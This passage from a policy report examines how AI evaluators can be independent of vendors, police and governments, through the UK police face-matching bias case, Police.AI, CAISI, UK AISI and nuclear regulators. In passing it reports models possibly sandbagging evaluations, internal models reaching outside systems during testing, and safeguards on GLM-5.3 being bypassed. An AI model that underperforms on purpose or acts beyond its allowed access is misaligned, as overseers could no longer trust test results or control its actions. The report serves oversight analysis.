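The laboratory's figures are not enough to answer that question. If real searches had behaved like the laboratory's, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lowered the match rate from 56% to about 51%, not 14%. The police have not disclosed their settings, so these thresholds are only an illustration. One possible reason for the difference is image quality. The laboratory's photos were mostly good, while CCTV stills are often poor, so true matches may score lower in practice and drop out when the threshold rises. Another is the size of the national database, which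 holds about 19 million photos, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database. In a larger database, more false matches can score above the threshold.

The forces were right to object if poor images caused most of the drop, but if the size of the database caused it, they were asking to restore false matches. The police could have checked a sample of past searches to count how many potential matches had turned out to be the right person. Wilding and Boffey's account of the NPCC documents includes complaints about usefulness but no such count.

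The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, about fifteen months after police chiefs did, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal the following week. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office estimates that forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. At that rate, they would have run about 350,000 between the reversal and the report's publication.

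The Home Office and the NPCC still refused to say which threshold the police were using. The Home Office did say that, at the operational setting, the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches. This suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because only those thresholds reached that rate in the laboratory's results. The department also wrote that the software was more likely to return some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". That wording is mild if the threshold was 0.80, where nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman outside the database returned somebody else.

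The Home Office's main defence is human review. A trained operator and an investigating officer both check each potential match, and police treat the result as intelligence, never as evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although the number of people officers questioned by mistake is unknown. The laboratory didn't test the human checks. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) summarises research from Northumbria University, which found that human review of police AI often exists in name only. That finding covers police AI generally and doesn't show that database operators are careless, but whether their checks catch the errors still needs to be tested.

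Two elected police and crime commissioners, John Tizard and Chris Nelson, were less reassured. In a statement from their association, the APCC, they said it seemed clear that police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

The Home Office was also slow to replace the software. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and had since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a different algorithm, which it said showed no significant bias, and expected to have it in operation in 2026. By November 2026 it was promising that forces could start using it in 2027.

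### From a threshold to a prompt

A face matcher is narrow AI, so the laboratory could count its errors. Anyone can now see from the results roughly what a force gains and risks by lowering the threshold. Even so, the public found out what the police had decided only after over a year and a leak of internal documents.

The prompt is the nearest thing to a threshold in a general-purpose tool, but it has no scale and may change with every case. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal criticised a victim's statement that a police officer had produced with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the officer uploaded the victim's interview, asked for a statement that would reach the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline, and told the software to aim for "the highest sentence" and make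 the judge weep.

An evaluator could have run the same interview through Copilot with a neutral prompt and found nothing wrong. Cardoso describes a different failure at West Midlands Police, where Copilot produced false information about violence at a game in Amsterdam. Officers failed to check it, and the force banned fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match partly on that basis. A useful evaluation would have to cover the software, the instructions officers give it and the checks they make afterwards.

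The evaluator therefore depends more on the police force than it would when testing a face matcher. The force could provide polished example prompts from its training material, which may differ greatly from what a tired detective types at the end of a shift. To prevent this, the evaluator would need to draw its own random sample of real prompts and outputs from the force's logs.

An independent body would also need to decide which errors matter for each task. Possible police uses range from translating interviews to summarising material for charging decisions, according to *LLM Evaluation* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). An invented detail in a summary might lead prosecutors to charge someone on weak evidence. In a strong case, it might give the defence a reason to attack a truthful witness. A force that wants more charges will notice errors that damage strong cases sooner than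 errors that lead to charges on weak evidence, which is a reason for someone else to define the test.

### Police.AI as promoter and tester

Police.AI, which ministers launched on 10 June 2026, is now responsible for testing such tools for forces in England and Wales. It developed out of the NPCC's own AI portfolio, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). Its head, Alex Murray, was previously the NPCC's lead on AI.

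The Home Office is funding the centre with £75m over three years (Science and Technology in Policing, *Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026). According to the UK government's factsheet, the College of Policing hosts the centre, and the centre's director answers to the College's chief executive and board, who in turn answer to the Home Secretary. A grant agreement sets the centre's yearly objectives in line with the Home Secretary's priorities for the police. The government plans to move the centre into a new National Police Service once that exists, which would make the tester part of a police organisation.

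Police.AI is meant to promote AI as well as assess it. In January, Science and Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) announced that the centre would take adoption "further and faster" while ensuring robust testing. Its AI Lab will develop tools, adjust commercial models for police work and test both. Another part of the centre will help pay forces' set-up and training costs for tools that the Lab has developed, adjusted, tested or assured. A team that has spent months improving a tool may become attached to it, even without a financial interest.

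The centre's first-year priorities include assistants for case files and for disclosure, the process of giving the defence relevant evidence. If the Lab found that its case-file assistant often left out details as important as the nurse's note about bruising, publishing that result would be good evaluation but would delay a product the centre exists to deliver.

Police.AI is responsible both for enforcing caution about Microsoft Copilot and for getting police forces to use it. It helped to develop a national training course on Copilot, which takes about ten minutes, and planned to open a Copilot Centre of Excellence in autumn 2026 to support adoption. According to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), the course tells officers not to use Copilot for anything that forms part of the evidence unless they have specific approval, which is a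 sensible restriction.

The centre has promised a public registry of the AI that forces use, with a first version due in autumn 2026. It will explain what each tool does, why a force uses it, what risks it poses and how the force has reduced them. The government expects every chief constable to contribute. The factsheet doesn't commit the centre to publishing its full test results, and Bland points out that a registry can list a tool without recording whether it worked.

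Police.AI can't formally stop a force from using a tool, because its assessments don't bind chief officers, and it leaves ethical judgements about tools to them. In practice, it has had some influence. According to VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, Murray led an intervention in the summer of 2026 in which forces were told to stop using AI to prepare court statements and for some other criminal justice tasks. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) links the intervention to concerns about accuracy and provenance, and notes that a Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot in case paperwork.

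The pause is good evidence that a body close to the police can inconvenience them. But the NPCC's order on the face-matching threshold also came from within policing, and it lasted only a month. A pause over court statements may last longer, because judges and defence lawyers will punish mistakes in them. The centre would have less outside support if it told forces to stop using the internal summary tool, because errors in those summaries may never reach a courtroom.

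### The case for an in-house centre

The police and the Home Office have good reasons to want AI evaluation expertise inside policing. People who work with case files know which abbreviations matter and where officers cut corners. The Lab will have a protected environment where forces can try models on data before using them in live work. An outside body would have to negotiate access to that data and learn the work from scratch.

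An in-house centre was also quick to set up, because the government could create Police.AI without a new law. It began work in April 2026, while the Northumbria researchers were still mapping AI tools in policing and the courts. They found 70, of which 27 were live and around 34 were in pilots or trials. Waiting for a statutory body would have left forces to assess most of these alone. Mark Rowley, head of the Metropolitan Police, argued in June that forces shouldn't have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology.

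Chief officers are accountable for their forces' use of AI to elected police and crime commissioners, until the government abolishes and replaces those posts. If an outside body chose the tools, a chief could blame it when something went wrong.

Cardoso, who works for the civil liberties group Liberty, accepts Rowley's point about separate laws for each technology but wants a general law and a regulator with real powers. She argues that voluntary oversight has failed and that forces are "marking their own homework". She would give Police.AI the power to regulate and have the government fund new tools only if a force has shown they are effective, safe and compatible with people's rights.

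Making Police.AI a regulator would give it authority but not independence, because it would be judging tools it had built and encouraged forces to adopt. Conditions on central funding would be easier to introduce, but Bland notes that forces buy most of their AI locally, without central money. Bland would instead expand the checks forces already carry out when buying AI to include a requirement to report each tool's effects.

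The people who hold a chief officer to account need to know what the tests found, and in the facial recognition case the data protection regulator didn't know. This weakens the accountability argument for keeping a laboratory inside policing. Operational knowledge and speed are better reasons, but they don't require the same organisation to decide what counts as an acceptable result. A separate body could do that and repeat some of the tests, while Police.AI prepared data, ran tests and helped forces improve their tools.

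### Independent bodies, proposed and promised

The charity JUSTICE proposed such a body on 2 December 2025, two days before the Home Office published the Cognitec results. Its *AI in policing* recommends an independent central organisation that would set mandatory technical and governance standards, and help forces test tools against those standards and write the standards into vendor contracts. The standards would be statutory codes, like the Forensic Science Regulator's. A citizens' panel or assembly would give the public a say. According to The Justice Gap, tools that met the standards would carry a "Kitemark", a British quality label.

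Murray supported the call for a central body. The one he now leads has the central expertise JUSTICE wanted, but lacks the independence and the power to set binding standards. JUSTICE's own design also puts independence at some risk, though less, because its body would support innovation and help forces with testing. That body would regulate through general standards, whereas Relins and Birks want a decision on each application.

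The government has separately promised an independent watchdog for facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, says the watchdog will take over and expand the functions of existing oversight bodies and have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that in extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The government also plans to require rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

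| | Police.AI | JUSTICE's proposed body | Planned watchdog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Launched June 2026 | Proposed December 2025 | Announced November 2026, awaiting legislation |
| Technologies | AI across policing | AI across policing | Biometrics, facial recognition and similar |
| Helps forces adopt tools | Yes | Helps with testing and contracts | No such role announced |
| Power over a force | Advice and informal pressure | Mandatory standards | Enforcement, with an injunction in extreme cases |

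An injunction would have been a useful threat in 2024, when forces wanted the lower threshold back. But an injunction applies after a force has broken a rule, so its effect would depend on whether the rules set a maximum error rate or left the threshold to the police. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that wants broad bans on live facial recognition, argues in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* that an independent body should approve or refuse each request to use it under any exceptions. That would protect people from a biased setting better than an injunction would, though it could be too slow for an urgent search.

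Critics also worry that the government decided to expand police use of facial recognition before it created the watchdog. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), from the research project behind the Northumbria study, asked for reassurance that this decision hadn't already been made. The government has since provided funding to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. A new watchdog will therefore oversee forces that already rely on the technology.

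The current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan on 17 November but listed several gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks whether the new body will have enough resources and who will judge whether an individual application works and is acceptable. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which would create the body, before Parliament.

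The watchdog's announced remit covers biometrics and surveillance, and doesn't obviously extend to a tool that summarises case files, though Webster expects Parliament to be able to add other technologies later. A force that misused a face-matching tool could end up in court, but its chief officer would still choose its summarising tool, on the advice of a centre that wants forces to adopt more AI.

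## Independence from the government of the day

Moving Police.AI out of the police wouldn't make it independent, because the Home Secretary would still fund it and set its priorities. Relins and Birks want their evaluator to be independent of the government as well. This is harder to arrange than independence from vendors or police forces, since a government usually creates the evaluator, pays for it and can close it.

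### What a government stands to gain or lose

Governments that test AI usually also promote it. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a website about the administration's AI policy, presents AI development as a race that America intends to win. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, exists mainly to encourage economic growth. According to Transformer, this conflict of interest has led some members of Congress to consider moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War. But those departments have their own interests. Energy, for example, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

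Governments also buy AI. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. A government that has installed a model across its departments has much the same reason to dislike a bad result as a police force does.

A government can also come into conflict with an AI supplier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in 2026 the US administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Unlike a vendor, which wants its own product to pass, a government may want one company to pass and another to fail, so its influence can make an evaluation too harsh as well as too lenient.

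Some findings are also sensitive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Some secrecy is justified, but outsiders can't tell whether officials are withholding a report to protect the public or to avoid embarrassment.

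Political control can bring back the vendor influence that public funding was supposed to remove. A company that can't choose or pay the evaluator may still be able to lobby the minister who controls it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the administration's susceptibility to outside interests among the reasons to doubt its oversight of AI.

### Six levers and the protections against them

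A government can influence an evaluator without asking anyone to change a result. Legislation can provide some protection against each of the main ways of doing this.

| Lever | How a government could use it | Legal protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Choose a loyal head, or leave the post empty | Required qualifications, legislative approval, a deadline for filling vacancies |
| Removal | Dismiss a head who publishes an awkward finding | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated causes |
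| Budget | Cut funding after a critical report | Funding for several years, or a levy set in law |
| Remit | Tell the evaluator to stop studying a type of harm | Duties written into statute |
| Reporting line | Move supervision to an office with a stake in the result | A named supervisor and a ban on instructions about individual tests |
| Permission to publish | Delay or block reports | A duty to publish by a deadline, with narrow exceptions |

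The protections depend on one another. If the law makes the body's head hard to dismiss but lets one minister make the appointment, the minister has more reason to choose a loyalist. If the law covers both appointment and dismissal but ignores vacancies, the government can rely on an acting head, whom it may replace at any time. A duty to publish may be the easiest protection to enforce, because a missed deadline is visible to everyone, unlike a minister's private request.

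### Independence in law and in conduct

Political scientists measure formal independence by reading the laws that govern an agency. The best-known index comes from Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002), a study of European regulators. It scores each agency from 0 to 1 on questions in five groups: the status of its head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. On dismissal, an agency scores 1 if nobody can dismiss its head and 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy. It scores 0.33 if the law doesn't mention dismissal, and 0 if whoever made the appointment can end it at will. The index averages the answers within each group, then averages the groups:

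formal independence = (head + board + relations + autonomy + powers) ÷ 5

The equal weights are convenient but can mislead. An agency whose head the minister could dismiss at any time would still score at least 0.8 if it had perfect scores in the other four groups.

Formal independence does not always predict how independently regulators act. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared scores like Gilardi's with evidence of how 16 European regulators dealt with politicians, including partisan appointments and political influence over budgets. He concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, however, found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice.

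In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2015) studied more than 700 senior appointments in Western Europe and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the top jobs at agencies with more formal independence. A plausible explanation is that governments take more care over appointments they can't easily reverse. Legal protection still seems worth having, but a law that protects an agency's head from dismissal also needs to make the appointment process more open.

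CAISI and UK AISI would both score close to zero on Gilardi's index. Neither body's head has a statutory fixed term or statutory protection from dismissal, and neither body has regulatory powers. Even so, their experiences in 2026 were very different.

### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department created CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. The institute started partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Because Congress had never defined the institute's duties, the next administration could change them without a vote.

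In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Its new job was to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. The Commerce Department also made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and its work on national security risks, so much of the testing could continue. But being responsible for enhancing American innovation gives CAISI a reason to want the products it evaluates to succeed.

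In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became head of CAISI and lost the job within four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. A Commerce official, however, told The Daily Signal that the department chose someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. That person was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A former Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's models would have had a conflict of interest to manage, but the objection Transformer describes was to the company itself.

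In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department then removed the announcement from its website without explanation. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes the department, the intelligence agencies and officials sympathetic to the industry as fighting over AI policy at the time.

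On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing the results inside the government. It appears to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the government forced them offline that month, but Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision.

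Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Nearly sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, there was still no permanent head.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. An informal reporting line is harder to check than a formal one because it may leave no instruction for Congress to request.

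Congress has considered two proposals that would make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write CAISI's current duties into law and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. As Transformer describes them, though, neither proposal seems to directly address a minister dismissing CAISI's head or withholding a report.

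### What the publication order covered

Outsiders know about the June order only from unnamed sources, so its exact scope is uncertain. It can't have been a complete ban, because CAISI published three assessments over roughly the next hundred days, all of Chinese models.

CAISI (2026) released the first assessment, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on 17 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Moonshot AI model, followed six days later. The third, in September, covered GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The table compares them with CAISI's earlier assessment of DeepSeek's models (2025).

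| Published | Model | A main finding | Results on propaganda or censorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | Answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common attack, against 8% for US models | Repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as US models |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | None among the key findings |
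| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models | None, cyber only |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download | None, cyber only |

The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST also lists new guidance from the centre on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. It lists no new assessment devoted to an American model.

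The order may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because such assessments were already rare. NIST lists a joint pre-release test of a model with UK AISI, but that dates from the AI Safety Institute period. The individual models it lists as assessed under the CAISI name are all Chinese, although it also mentions collaboration with American developers. The order mostly affects reports that might have followed from the agreements signed in May.

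National security explains only part of this pattern. A report on an unreleased American model could expose a weakness before the developer fixes it, while a Chinese model that anyone can download is already available to attackers. But reporting which free model is best at hacking could also help an attacker choose one. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. If CAISI can responsibly publish a report on that model, it could probably publish at least a summary on an American model after its release.

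The selection also suits a government that wants American companies to win. Budd, a Republican who asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, praised its earlier reports for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Each report may be accurate, and the Kimi K3 assessment reports that the Chinese model outperformed GLM-5.2. But a reader who sees the weaknesses of only one country's models can't make a fair comparison.

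Separately, CAISI seems to have stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda. The president's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study Chinese models for censorship and, "as appropriate", publish the results. CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such results, and asked whether it would test for propaganda in future. Protecting American companies wouldn't explain the omission, since the findings made their Chinese rivals look worse. The government could have had diplomatic reasons, or CAISI could have given priority to cyber risks.

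### UK AISI and the EU AI Office

UK AISI has been luckier than CAISI, but its legal position is hardly stronger. It belongs to DSIT, the science department, which also promotes the British AI industry and encourages public services to use AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, so the department in charge of the institute was seeking to work with a company that the institute evaluates.

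A minister made that change by announcement, as Lutnick did four months later. The change seems to have affected research less than the new name implied, since the institute was still recruiting for teams on human influence and alignment in October 2026 and has continued to find weaknesses in leading American models. Nothing suggests that ministers have suppressed a finding, but they have had fewer reasons to try, because Britain has no company comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic. A critical report on a frontier model therefore rarely damages a leading British company. A report that stopped a British public service from using a model it had already bought would be a better test of the institute's independence.

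Kyle said in November 2024 that the government would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have put some legal distance between it and ministers. Two years later it was still part of DSIT. Some of the institute's influence comes from being close to ministers. Transformer notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Leung could make sure ministers heard about a serious finding, but might also have had to advise them on a policy that the finding undermined.

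The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three, because the AI Act defines its main tasks and the Commission can't rewrite that law alone. EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. This protection is useful because governments have pushed for lighter rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for leaving the most general models to codes of conduct, and France and Germany both had promising developers.

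The EU's AI Office is not independent of the European Commission. It belongs to the department for digital policy, which also runs programmes to increase AI development and use in Europe, and its head is a Commission official with no special protection against being reassigned. The AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias" but sets no equivalent standard for the AI Office. A panel of independent scientific experts can alert the Office to risks, which makes those risks harder to ignore, but the Commission decides how to respond. If the Commission came under pressure during a trade dispute to enforce the Act less strictly against American developers, it would be responsible for both the trade talks and the enforcement.

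### Two nuclear regulators

Nuclear power provides a longer record of one organisation both promoting and regulating a technology. In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission both jobs. By the early 1970s critics in and outside Congress no longer trusted it to put safety first, and some of its own experts had publicly doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and split its work between a new energy agency, which took over research and development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing and safety and opened in January 1975.

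The NRC inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff and much of their outlook. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny reported that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced regulation. The legal split had removed the formal conflict, but four years had not been enough to change the staff's habits. In later decades the more common complaint was that the NRC was too slow and cautious, which is not what one would expect to hear about a regulator that serves its industry.

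Japan kept the two jobs together for much longer. Its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency and the power company TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all its electricity, according to the Japanese parliament's investigation commission (2012). The agency still had not made TEPCO fix the problem when a tsunami cut off the site's electricity in March 2011. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company, and called the disaster man-made.

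In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. It sits under the environment ministry, separate from the officials who promote nuclear power, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote it. The regulator wrote stricter standards and made every reactor meet them before restarting. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because the operator of the Tsuruga 2 reactor couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor.

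The new structure explains only part of this. Fukushima had also changed public opinion, and a regulator inside the old ministry would probably have become stricter too. Political pressure has also continued. In 2023 the government wanted reactors to run for longer than 60 years, and the authority approved the necessary rule change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new scientific knowledge nor safety had prompted the change. But he could vote against it in public, which a civil servant in the old agency could not have done.

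The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later lost some of its protection from the government of the day. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A year later the Supreme Court made such limits on removal largely ineffective.

### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

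On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal over policy. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

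Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases in its own proceedings, and choosing when to sue and what penalty to seek. An American version of the body that Relins and Birks propose would do similar things when it set conditions on a use of AI or suspended that use. Congress could give such a body binding powers, but almost certainly couldn't stop the president from dismissing its leaders.

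A body that only tested and reported might be treated differently. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an earlier contrast between enforcing the law and work of an "investigative and informative nature". But the Court didn't decide whether Congress could protect the head of a testing laboratory from removal. A laboratory inside the Commerce Department would have a weaker claim to that protection than one outside the executive branch.

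Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests that agencies of the legislative branch may also fall outside the rule. Congress already has one that resembles an evaluator, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and publishes its findings. Its head serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove them. An AI evaluator set up the same way could publish a finding that the president disliked, but it couldn't enforce anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law.

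The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to leave Lisa Cook on the central bank's board while her case continued (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Court relied partly on the nation's long tradition of protecting central banking from political interference, and a new AI commission would have no such tradition to cite.

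American law now puts two of the four requirements, authority and independence from the government, in conflict. The least bad response is probably to have a protected laboratory publish findings and a separate executive agency act on them. Congress can still use protections that don't restrict the president's power to remove the laboratory's head, such as required qualifications for the job and a statutory deadline for publishing. A president could dismiss the head for releasing a critical report, but the report would already be public.

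### The case for political control

Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court majority, also made a democratic argument against independence, reasoning that voters know whom to blame and vote out when one elected person controls the executive. This is persuasive for political choices that no test can settle, such as how many serious omissions to tolerate in a safeguarding summary.

The argument for political control doesn't extend to the measurements. Voters can't blame a minister for accepting a risk they have never heard of, so suppressing a finding weakens the accountability that political control is supposed to provide.

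Evaluators also need information that only the government has. Intelligence agencies know how hostile states attack computer networks, and an evaluator without that knowledge may test a model against the wrong threats. For this reason, Budd wants the NSA and CAISI to work together, with CAISI publishing as much as it can. That seems right, and it doesn't require the NSA to control the evaluator. Staff with security clearances could use classified information to design a test, then publish the results without the sensitive details. Someone outside the evaluator and the agency, such as a judge or a cleared committee of legislators, could settle disputes over what to withhold.

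The strongest practical objection to independence is that an evaluator kept at a distance from the government may have no influence on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the United States and China, where the people who know most about testing models often have little power over decisions. CAISI's marginal role in June 2026 fits that description. Some people told the Associated Press that working more closely with the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That may be true, but an evaluator can have a guaranteed right to brief the president without taking instructions from the president's staff.

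An independent body can also be wrong, slow or too friendly with the industry, and protecting its head from dismissal would then protect bad work. The *Slaughter* majority added that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. These are reasons to let a legislature or court remove the head for documented incompetence or dishonesty, and to have outsiders audit the body's methods. They are weaker reasons to let a minister alone remove the head, because the body's findings may embarrass that minister.

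Britain already has a model for separating expert findings from political decisions. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official economic forecasts, while the Chancellor decides on taxes and spending. The Chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the office's leaders, and cannot rewrite a forecast that makes the budget look bad. An AI evaluator could have the same protection. Ministers could still let police use a tool that had performed poorly, but they would have to give their reasons in public after the evaluator had published the result.

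## Enforcement: compelling access, setting conditions and suspending use

Even a fully independent evaluator can have no effect if a developer refuses to hand over its model, or if a police force reads a critical report and goes on using the tool. Relins and Birks therefore want their evaluator to have regulatory authority, which in practice means six powers: to demand documents, obtain the model, set conditions on its use, require new tests when it changes, suspend it, and impose fines. UK AISI and CAISI have none of these powers. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can use most of them against developers, but by early December 2026 it had publicly used only the power to demand information.

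### What developers give voluntarily

UK AISI's access began with a political promise that had no legal force. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of the companies had not yet given the institute a model before releasing it. Access had improved by late 2024, when the institute and its US counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

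CAISI has written agreements with developers. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Every major American developer now takes part, but participation is voluntary (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

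Evaluators need access to versions of a model both with and without safeguards. The specialists who got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax showed that someone could bypass its safeguards. With a version that never refuses, they could have spent their time measuring how accurate and useful its instructions were, which indicates how much harm to expect once someone bypasses the safeguards.

| Access | What it lets an evaluator do | What the evaluator may still miss |
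| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | Send prompts and read the answers | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Version without safeguards | Measure what the model could do for an attacker | Whether the safeguards work |
| The model's reasoning and internal activity | Look for signs that it recognised the test or held back | Problems that appear only in the company's own systems |
| Weights and hosting systems | Retrain the model and confirm which version is running | Other models that the company hasn't mentioned |
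| The same access as employees | See internal models, test records and incidents | Whatever the staff never recorded |

Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can offer only the finished product, allow only a few days for testing, or stop cooperating. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its setup couldn't reliably detect a model deliberately underperforming, and that its evaluators lacked some of the information they needed to interpret the results.

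Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for evaluators to get access to, because evaluators can't request a model they don't know exists. These models can also do harm before a release review would examine them. For example, the OpenAI and Anthropic models that reached outside systems over the summer did so during testing.

### Compelling documents and access

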